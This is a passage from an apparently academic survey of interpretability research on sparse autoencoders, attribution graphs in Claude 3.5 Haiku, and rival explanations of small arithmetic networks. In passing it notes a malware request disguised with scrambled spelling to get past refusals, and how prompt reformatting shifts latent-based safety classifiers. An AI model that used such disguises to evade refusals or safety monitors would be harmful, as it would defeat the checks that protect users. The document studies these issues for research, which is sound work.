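Conversely, a residual near zero may come from 17 fitted numbers that nobody can explain. In Craver's terms, that would be a summary of the interventions on one prompt. Interactions do little harm to an explanation if a short rule generates them, but a lot if each one needs its own measurement. In the account of Haiku's line breaks, for example, one rotation of a curve replaced a hundred interactions between position and width latents.

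Description length can help decide which combinations of features should have their own entries in a dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare a dictionary that has entries for A and B with one that has entries for "only A", "only B" and "both". A sparsity penalty always favours the larger dictionary, but its descriptions are not always shorter. If A and B each occur on 10 per cent of inputs, independently of each other, a description takes 0.94 bits per input with two entries and 0.95 with three. If they occur together on 8 per cent of inputs, two entries still need 0.94 bits but three need only 0.69, so adding an entry for "both" shortens the description. This rule depends only on the data, though, and the model may process even a very common pair as two separate features.

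### How both findings can be true

The small residuals and the lost latents are compatible because they concern different steps. The input determines which latents are active, and the active latents affect the output. Ma, Mei and Sala kept the input fixed and found that, in late layers, the effects of the active latents nearly add. Bolik and colleagues changed the input and found that the active latents for a phrase are not the union of those for its parts. A researcher who listed the latents for "yellow" and "shovel" separately would therefore add up the wrong effects for "yellow shovel", even if the effects of the latents active on the phrase added perfectly.

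Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a case in which effects add exactly. They trained linear safety classifiers on the latents of two language models. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so the inputs cannot interact. The researchers then varied the prompts without changing the underlying request, for instance by adding an irrelevant sentence or changing the format. Some latents responded repeatedly to these changes and contributed more than ten times as much to the change in the classifier's score as other latents with similar weights. Predicting the score for a new version of a prompt therefore requires knowing which latents will change, even though their effects add.

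These changes follow a pattern, so they may be predictable. In all 27 autoencoders that Mei and Ma examined, changing the context or format of a prompt affected the latents more than making small edits to its words or punctuation. They also selected latents that had responded consistently. On new versions of the prompts, these latents moved in the same direction 95 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for random latents.

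A latent that stays active can also have different effects in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent from Gemma 2 2B on many prompts and compared how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Removing a latent always subtracts the same direction from the activation, but few latents changed the output in a consistent direction. Latents connected with stored facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects that varied along only a few dimensions. Latents connected with operations, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase, mostly had scattered effects. Removing nine such latents still cut the model's accuracy from 100 to 18 per cent in a task where it had to learn arbitrary labels from the prompt, while removing nine other latents that were similarly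 active left it at 94 per cent on average.

Hoang and colleagues warn that a latent may be understandable and have a real effect, yet still be an unreliable variable for explanation or control. This is true if an explanation must give each latent one fixed effect. But a latent that helps to copy a word should favour a different word in every prompt, and "copies the word that came next" would describe it correctly each time. Predicting the output from that description also requires knowing where in the prompt the model gets the word from and how the word reaches the output.

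## Do circuits traced in language models match what the models compute?

Circuit tracing follows a computation from the words of a prompt to the next word the model produces. Researchers at Anthropic published the method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains and tests it, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model from the earlier line-break example. The researchers trace a more readable substitute rather than the model itself, and the substitute may or may not work in the same way.

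### A readable substitute

The substitute replaces the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder predicts the output of one MLP block. In the cross-layer version, a dictionary entry reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's block and of every later one:

predicted output of block k = D(1,k)z₁ + D(2,k)z₂ + … + D(k,k)zₖ

Here zⱼ lists how active each entry is at layer j, and D(j,k) contains the directions that those entries write to block k. Training keeps most entries inactive, as in a sparse autoencoder. Ameisen and colleagues call the entries features, but like latents, they need not match anything the model uses. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million entries, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

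Models often strengthen the same feature over several layers. A cross-layer transcoder can represent these repeats as one feature, which makes the resulting circuits shorter. On one prompt about capital cities, paths from input to output averaged 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders.

If researchers simply run the model with the transcoder in place of its MLP blocks, small errors build up from layer to layer. In a research model with 18 layers, this replacement model agreed with the original about the most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. (The test left out easy cases, where the original was more than 80 per cent confident.)

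To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws from each earlier one. They hold these patterns fixed, along with the factors that rescale the residual stream, and add back the transcoder's error at each layer. These corrections guarantee that the local replacement model's output exactly matches the original's, so the match is not evidence that the two models work alike.

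With these quantities fixed, the influence of a feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The sum of all the influences on t determines whether and how strongly t is active. An attribution graph shows these influences as connections between tokens, active features and possible outputs. The corrections appear as error nodes, which influence later nodes but have no inputs of their own, so the graph leaves their contributions unexplained.

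Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections between nodes. An algorithm scores each node by its influence on the output along all paths and keeps those that together account for about 80 per cent of that influence, which typically removes about nine nodes in ten. Researchers then read the remaining nodes and group by hand those that seem to do the same job. For example, when the model completes the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "Digital" in different forms and contexts. Researchers group them together because only the word's first letter matters here. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but found no method that was good enough.

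Finally, the researchers intervene in the original model, usually by setting a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation, and compare the effects with the graph. They hold the MLP outputs at their altered values over a range of layers, so the direct effects within that range are bound to match the graph. The informative results are the effects in later layers and, above all, the model's answer.

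### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", giving it a probability of 98 per cent. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model name a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features jointly promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to features for saying "Austin".

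When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active but the "say a capital" features hardly changed. The model's most likely answers became Albany and Sacramento, the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

They also suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They did the same with features from prompts about other cities.

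| Features activated instead of Texas | Strength of activation | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

A memorised link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain these answers, because the prompt still contained "Dallas" when Haiku answered "Sacramento". The answer seems to depend on both the state features and the "say a capital" features, rather than on the state features alone, because Texas features did not produce "Austin" once the "say a capital" features were suppressed.

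The swaps are rougher than exchanging recorded values, as the test for causal abstraction does. Lindsey and colleagues set the Texas features to minus twice their normal activation, and features for places outside the United States had to be set to eight times theirs. They suggest that these places fit the circuit less naturally, which is plausible because the prompt asks about a state. Such strong interventions can also put a model in conditions that never occur in ordinary use.

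A Texas step shared across cities would let a model answer many combinations of city and question from fewer stored facts. Suppose a model knows 500 cities in 50 states and can answer ten questions about the state that contains any given city. Storing every answer separately takes 5,000 facts, while going through the state takes 500 facts about cities and 500 about states. If Haiku works this way, damaging its link from Texas to Austin should spoil its answer for Houston as well as Dallas. The swaps on the Dallas prompt do not test this. The Texas step itself is probably not an artefact of the transcoder, because Arora and colleagues found a similar one in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B.

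### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Labels are less of a problem for addition, because there are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues could record what each feature does on all of them instead of guessing its role from passages of text. For 36 + 59, they found that Haiku works out the approximate size of the answer and its last digit along parallel paths. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to one for sums near 92. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to one for sums ending in 5, and the two sum features together favour 95.

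Lookup features provide an intermediate step. One of them is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Haiku has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits.

A simple argument shows why the model needs such a step. Before the threshold, a feature that reads both numbers directly has an input of the form p(a) + q(b) + c, where p depends only on the first number and q only on the second. Suppose we want a single feature to respond whenever the sum is 5. Its input must be above the threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But

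[p(1) + q(4) + c] + [p(2) + q(3) + c] = [p(1) + q(3) + c] + [p(2) + q(4) + c]

If both inputs on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4. A lookup feature avoids this by responding to every problem with one particular pair of last digits. Later features can combine several lookup features to represent "the sum ends in 5".

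The results of the interventions mostly matched the graph. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the path for the last digit and left the approximate path largely intact. Haiku then answered 98, as though it had used the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers.

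When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. Yet the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same kinds of feature as before. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, which is a different process from learning to add. In Craver's terms, Haiku gave a how-possibly model of its own arithmetic, because the school method would produce every correct answer but the graph shows a different method.

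### Heuristics and rotations

Two other accounts of addition in language models sound quite different. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics". One neuron might respond when the first number lies in a certain range, and another when the sum leaves a certain remainder. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and the correct answer ends up with the highest total.

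Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They started from the way these models represent numbers, which they describe as a helix. A number a is represented by nine quantities, namely a itself and

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Ameisen and colleagues report that the models kept much of their accuracy when only this part of the activations remained. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining rotations, much as the small network does in addition modulo 113. To add 36 and 59 on the circle with period 10, a model would combine angles of 216 and 324 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, the same position as 180, which is the angle for numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the angle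 for 95.

As in the small network, one circle alone may separate neighbouring numbers poorly. Neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart on the first circle but only 3.6 degrees apart on the second, so the first can determine the last digit while the second gives the approximate size. Haiku separates the last digit from the approximate size in much the same way.

The accounts therefore conflict less than their names suggest. The studies that found heuristics and rotations both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the two accounts differ largely in their level of detail. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe individual neurons as sums of waves with a threshold, and such a neuron could look like a heuristic to someone who examined only that neuron. Haiku is a different model, and its graph also shows simple heuristics feeding into more precise ones.

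Some disagreement remains. Ameisen and colleagues found features for sums that begin with particular digits, which the four circles do not describe well. They also accept that some of their less important, roughly periodic features may be by-products of the circles. Lookup features and rotations should also respond differently to damage. One entry in a table of digit sums could fail alone, while damage to the circle with period 10 should affect every last digit.

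### How much the graphs leave out

The usual measures of a circuit's faithfulness compare the model's performance with and without it. Barez and colleagues give two of them:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit) / (normal performance)

sufficiency = (performance with only the circuit) / (normal performance)

If a model's score is normally 0.90, falls to 0.27 without the circuit, and is 0.72 when only the circuit works normally, the circuit's necessity is 0.7 and its sufficiency is 0.8. These scores can mislead when a model has backup circuits. If two circuits can each do the whole task alone, both have a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0, although the model may use both. The scores can also depend heavily on what researchers substitute for the activations they remove.

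A third measure is used when patching from one input into another. It is the share of the difference between the two outputs that the patch recovers. This share can exceed 1 or fall below 0, especially when the outputs hardly differ. A 2026 version keeps it between 0 and 1.

Attribution graphs need other measures because they contain error nodes. The completeness score is the share of nodes' inputs, weighted by each node's importance, that comes from features or tokens rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces all the way back to the tokens. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, so 39 per cent of the influence on the output began in error nodes. With ordinary transcoders, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

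The replacement score is lower because losses multiply along a path. If a fifth of the input at each step comes from errors, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the influence remains after two steps, and 0.41 after four. Pruning leaves out more. In a graph for another acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70.

The graphs for some prompts are much worse than average. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show why the model refused.

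These scores describe only the substitute, so a graph without error nodes could still show the wrong mechanism. To compare the substitute with the model, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect in the model. They also made the same changes in both the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew with each layer, particularly in the size of the effects. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse.

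Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level but leave a lot of room for improvement. That seems right, because the evidence for a step from a group of Dallas features to a group of Texas features is much stronger than the evidence for any single connection between features in those groups. The published cases also overrepresent the method's successes, since Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

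### The right output by another route

Small examples show how a transcoder can get every output right and still misrepresent the computation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses a model that takes the absolute value of each number in a list:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder normally learns these two pieces for each number. But when Olah made the list (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) account for 5 per cent of the training data, the transcoder also learned a feature for the whole list. It can then represent the list with one active feature instead of three, although the model itself processes this list like any other.

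The difference appears when the input changes slightly. In a simplified version, the extra feature handles the list alone and writes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs. For the original list, this correctly gives 1, 1 and 1. If the first number falls to 0.9, the model's output is 0.9, 1 and 1, but the transcoder's is 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Olah found that he could largely remove the memorised feature by also training the transcoder to match how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. He presents this result as preliminary and does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in models with superposition.

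Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps that the network performs. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced the activations perfectly but used no second-layer features. It had one first-layer feature for each of the four inputs whose answer is yes, and these features wrote the answer directly. In the network itself, however, cutting the link between the layers destroys the answer.

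The sparsity penalty encourages this because an active feature can write to another layer with little increase in the penalty. The penalty can similarly favour one "blue square" latent over separate latents for colour and shape.

In this example, the transcoder replaced a rule for combining parts with a list of combinations, which is the most important failure for explaining combinatorial behaviour. But this shortcut gets harder as the number of combinations grows. With ten pairs instead of two, a network of the same design would need 21 neurons, while the list would need 1,024 entries.

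Real models show signs of the same tendency. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence in a cross-layer transcoder's graphs came from the first two layers. Ordinary transcoders spread active features and influence more evenly across layers. This evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true circuits in these models.

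A tendency to skip steps can't explain why the Texas step appeared in the Dallas graph. It might explain the direct connection from Dallas to "Austin", which Lindsey and colleagues took as a sign that Haiku also uses a shortcut.

### Attention

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they show what information moves from one token to another but not why it moves. Sometimes the reason is all that needs explaining. If "Aunt" appears again in a text that has mentioned "Aunt Sally", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally", but that explains little. It shows none of the mechanism found in small transformers, where an early attention head marks each token with the one before it and a later head looks for a token marked "Aunt".

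The same happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Haiku correctly answers B, and the graph traces this to the "B" beside 1945, but it does not show how the model picked out 1945 or connected it with its letter. That connection is a case of binding, so graphs with fixed attention are likely to miss an important part of how models handle combinations.

An attention score multiplies a vector from one token by a vector from another. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, so a high score can be broken down into the contribution of each pair. With 235 active features on each token, each score has about 55,000 pairs. In July 2025 Anthropic published a method that explains attention patterns through these interactions between features and adds the interactions to attribution graphs.

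Barez and colleagues describe another approach. In 2026, Florent Draye and others fine-tuned a trained language model so that each attention head draws on only a few tokens. Its performance stayed close to the original's, and its attribution graphs became simpler because fewer components carried information between features. As with weight-sparse models, these graphs explain only the altered model unless researchers can link it to the original. Other work from 2026 avoids using a substitute model by tracing circuits for individual prompts in the original model's own components, which are harder to interpret than features.

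### One answer or a general ability

An attribution graph explains why a model gave one answer to one prompt. Joshi and colleagues warn that an intervention may show what would have changed the output on a particular run, but the result does not apply to other inputs without a general model of how the system works. The Dallas graph therefore explains a single event, though the swaps extend it a little, since the rest of the circuit handled five other places correctly.

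The same features do not always recur across prompts where one would expect them to. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Grouping features by hand hides this, because a "say 'during'" group could contain different features on each prompt.

Lindsey and colleagues came closer to explaining combinations, using prompts that ask for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They could separately change the operation (from opposite to synonym), the word (from "small" to "hot") and the language, and Haiku usually gave the expected answer. Two operations, two words and three languages make twelve possible questions, and an account with separate parts for each choice covers them all. Of 27 features they identified as shared between languages, 20 were active in all three prompts. However,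 the graph does not explain an important effect of the "opposite" features, because that effect acts through attention.

Addition is the best evidence that traced circuits can capture a general ability. Each influence in a graph depends partly on the prompt and partly on fixed weights. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda also used this division in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Ameisen and colleagues examined the fixed part for features that are active on addition problems and found a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59, in which lookup features for many pairs of digits lead to the appropriate sums.

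Lindsey and colleagues found that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic exercises, on tables of astronomical measurements and references to academic journals. In one reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year of publication, 1995, which it can work out by adding the volume number to the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

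Outside such narrow domains, the fixed weights are hard to interpret. Features that are never active together can have strong weights between them because millions of features share the same residual stream. Researchers can filter out these pairs by keeping only features that occur together, but this also removes pairs in which one feature suppresses the other, and those can matter. Haiku, for example, suppresses its features for declining to answer when it recognises the person in the question.

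## Can incompatible accounts pass the same tests?

An account of a network can reproduce all its answers and pass every intervention test a researcher tries, while competing accounts do equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to explanations in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, where a behaviour has an identifiable explanation if only one account meets the standards that researchers have set. They searched very small networks exhaustively and almost never found just one such account.

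### Thousands of accounts of one small network

The main example Méloux and colleagues use is a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes exclusive OR, so it outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1. An explanation must specify which logic gates the network uses and which neurons compute them. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they contain different gates or place the same gates in different parts of the network.

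One search started with circuits. It tested every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 got every answer right. The neurons in each of these circuits could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total. The other search started with two algorithms for exclusive OR and looked for places in the network where the swap test for causal abstraction gives a perfect score. It found 159, including some for each algorithm.

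A simpler network than theirs shows how one circuit can have two readings:

p = a + b, q = 2 − a − b; answer yes if neither p nor q is zero

Anyone who reads p and q as logic gates has to decide which values count as "on". If 1 and 2 both count, p means "at least one input is 1", q means "at most one input is 1", and the network outputs yes when p and q are both on. If only 2 counts, p means "both inputs are 1", q means "neither input is 1", and the network outputs yes when p and q are both off.

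| Inputs | p | q | p and q if 1 counts as on | p and q if only 2 counts | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | off, on | off, on | no |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | on, on | off, off | yes |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | on, off | on, off | no |

Both readings fit all ordinary inputs, but only one passes the swap test. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 0, 0 and replaces p with its value from the input 0, 1. Then p rises from 0 to 1, and the network's answer changes from no to yes. The answer should change if 1 counts as on, but not if only 2 does, because p would still be off.

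Swaps did not narrow the possible accounts of Méloux and colleagues' networks to one, though. This may be partly because the test lets researchers ignore some of a network's states. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an account to cover all of them unless there is causal evidence for leaving a part out. Preferring the simplest account did not narrow the choice to one either.

Their counts probably overstate the problem, because a circuit with one superfluous connection counts as different from the same circuit without it. But two really different algorithms both passed the swap test perfectly. In networks trained on various logic gates, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five also raised the median number of circuit-based explanations from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match in the swap test, and none had exactly one circuit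 with one reading.

Exclusive OR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs. When networks of a fixed size learned several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for accounts of combinatorial behaviour, because there are fewer roles that a neuron serving many combinations could play. Still, a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

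### Mappings that can fit anything

The swap test uses a mapping from activations to an algorithm's variables. Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping may be any reversible function, then under five assumptions every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, so the test cannot rule out any of these algorithms.

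The assumptions are fairly mild. The possible inputs must be countable, as finite texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, so that the network never loses information about its input. At every layer, each possible answer must have some activation that leads to it. The network must also solve the task and be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

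A researcher who wants to show that a network uses some variable M can pass the test without knowing how the network computes anything. Her mapping translates each activation into a code, with one slot for M and the rest for everything else. She swaps the M slots of two runs and translates the result back into an activation. If the proposed algorithm now outputs yes, she defines the mapping so that this code translates into an activation for which the network also outputs yes. Such an activation always exists, and because every input has its own activation, her code can keep track of which inputs she combined. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting.

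They then tried to learn such mappings in practice, using reversible neural networks. One task was to decide whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, as in the earlier example of shapes and faces. When the mappings were rotations, scores fell in the third layer of a small network, which suggests that the algorithm's variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With more powerful mappings, scores no longer fell there, and even an untrained network scored over 80 per cent.

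The other task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Powerful mappings gave perfect scores on untrained Pythia models of every size, and high scores on small trained models that never learn the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes the network can do the task. Since these models can't, the mapping must have supplied much of the solution.

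Even these mappings could not make the network for comparing pairs fit an algorithm that first copies one of the objects, perhaps because the mappings were not powerful enough. A mapping trained on sentences with some names also failed on sentences with other names.

The obvious reply is to allow only linear mappings, but that restriction needs a justification. In the sentence task, scores with linear mappings rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues tend to see this as support for linear representations but admit they cannot formalise the intuition. A better argument is that a layer begins by multiplying its incoming activations by weights, so it can read a direction in one step. By contrast, a mapping with eight layers may perform a computation that the network never does.

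This makes linear mappings a sensible default, but it does not show that networks represent everything linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way, though in 2025 they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents like this. Linear mappings can also mislead, as in the earlier network with three hidden units, where a direction that the network does not use passed every swap.

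The failure on new names suggests a restriction that is easier to defend. Researchers can require a mapping of any form to work on inputs unlike those they used to choose it. New sentences with the same names are not different enough, because the powerful mappings often worked on those too.

### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have compared rival accounts most closely on modular addition. The trigonometric algorithm described earlier adds numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 becomes 300 + 90 = 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30 degrees, or one o'clock.

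In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that the algorithm's formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the scores their small transformer gives to possible answers. Removing the five main frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved its performance.

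*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the clock algorithm and reports evidence of a different one in a transformer whose attention is constant. Both algorithms first place a and b on a circle. The clock must then multiply quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b, which ordinary attention can do. A network with constant attention averages the two points instead.

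The point halfway between 10 and 3 lies inside the circle, at an angle of 15 degrees. The midpoint of 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, lies at 195 degrees, on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side. Each answer has its own line, and the regions around these lines look like pairs of pizza slices. Doubling either angle gives 30 degrees, the angle for 1. A network can get this effect from absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily.

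For numbers that wrap round at n, the two algorithms give these scores to an answer c:

clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/n)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. With n = 12 and k = 1, it is 0.97 for 0 + 1 but 0.26 for 10 + 3. For opposite hours it is zero. The midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, so the pizza algorithm cannot distinguish 1 + 7 = 8 from 2 + 8 = 10.

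Zhong and colleagues told the two algorithms apart by using the pizza algorithm's weakness on opposite inputs. They studied addition modulo 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle but many pairs are nearly so. When they kept only one of the constant-attention network's circles, it failed at particular values of a − b, as expected of the pizza algorithm. Overall accuracy was 33 per cent with one circle and 91 per cent with three, so the circles compensate for one another's errors. When the circles were tested singly, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variance in the network's scores and the clock formula for 75 per cent. In an ordinary transformer, accuracy did not depend on a − b.

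The rival accounts of these two networks describe the same parts combined in different ways. A list of features would not have revealed the difference, because both networks represent numbers by circles. Removing whole frequencies would not have revealed it either, since both algorithms need them.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas both carry out a loose version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

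A periodic neuron can supply this kind of information. In addition modulo 66, a neuron with frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it responds equally to all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6. Modulo 67, which is prime, the repeats don't line up exactly with whole numbers, so the neuron responds similarly, but not equally, to numbers about six apart. Each frequency narrows down the answer differently, and together they identify it. McCracken and colleagues predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n, and they found this in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks. In most settings, the networks also kept their accuracy when the researchers replaced each neuron's activity with a few fitted waves.

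On this view, clocks and pizzas are two ways of implementing one algorithm. Several of the same researchers went further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025), arguing that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. They examined all the neurons of one frequency together, just before the ReLU. In both supposed types of network, including two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, the activations formed the filled disc of the pizza account, and two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variance. They proved that a disc must appear if every neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b with the same phase. Networks that receive the two numbers side by side, without first adding their vectors, form a torus instead, and flattening it gives the disc.

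This is strong evidence about the neurons' inputs, drawn from hundreds of trained networks. It does not explain why the scores of Zhong and colleagues' ordinary transformer depended much less on a − b than those of the constant-attention network. Two networks can form the same disc and use it differently. Whether they follow the same algorithm depends on how much detail one includes in an algorithm. The loose version of the remainder theorem covers both networks, but predicting which sums fail when only one circle is left requires the extra factor in the pizza formula.

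### Three accounts of combining rearrangements

Modular addition is an example of a group. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other and, unlike in addition, the order matters. Researchers have trained networks with one hidden layer to take two rearrangements, x and y, and output the result of doing y and then x. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 such pairs.

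Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, built on the trigonometric algorithm. One can represent each rearrangement by a matrix in such a way that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the rearrangements. In their account, the network turns x and y into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer z as follows:

score(z) = trace of [matrix(x) × matrix(y) × inverse of matrix(z)]

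The trace is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal, and here it is largest when z is the right answer. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), which is twice the clock's score. Chughtai and colleagues supported the account by showing that each neuron's weights are combinations of the entries of a single basic kind of matrix. But in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) point out that Chughtai and colleagues treated the ReLU neurons as a black box. The account does not show how the network multiplies the matrices, which is the main step.

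Dashiell Stander and others then studied the same kind of network and proposed that it works by elimination. They observed that a neuron's weights are nearly constant across certain sets of rearrangements, called cosets. For instance, one neuron might check whether the result moves the object in position 2 to position 4. This depends only on where y moves the object in position 2 and which position x moves to position 4. If those two positions match, the neuron's inputs cancel. If the neuron fires, it raises the network's scores for answers that do not move the object in position 2 to position 4.

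Stander's team also ran interventions, and the results fitted this account. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which the account could not be true and got qualitatively similar results. So although the interventions could have counted against the account, they were weak evidence for it. The account also doesn't constrain the weights enough, because many different weights would make a neuron's inputs cancel in the right cases, including some with which the network would perform badly.

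Wu and colleagues found the missing constraint. In the simplest version of their account, the network assigns a number v to each of the five positions and has one neuron for every pair of a starting position j and a final position i:

neuron(i, j) = ReLU(v[position that x moves to i] − v[position to which y moves j])

The more active this neuron is, the more the network lowers the scores of answers that move j to i relative to other answers. Suppose the five numbers are 1 to 5, and y moves 2 to 3. If x moves 3 to 4, neuron(4, 2) gets 3 − 3 = 0 and is inactive. If x moves 5 to 4 instead, it gets 5 − 3 = 2, and the network lowers the scores of all answers that move 2 to 4 relative to the others.

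A single short argument shows that the right answer wins for all 14,400 pairs. Five neurons affect each answer, one for each starting position. For the right answer, the two positions in each neuron's formula are the same, so all five differences are zero and the answer loses no support. For a wrong answer, the differences are not all zero, but they add up to zero because each of the five numbers is added once and subtracted once. At least one difference must therefore be positive, so the answer loses support.

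This account explains what both earlier teams had seen in the weights. It also explains why the networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. A full circuit needs at least 25 neurons with the common kind and at least 100 with the rare one.

### Choosing between accounts by proof

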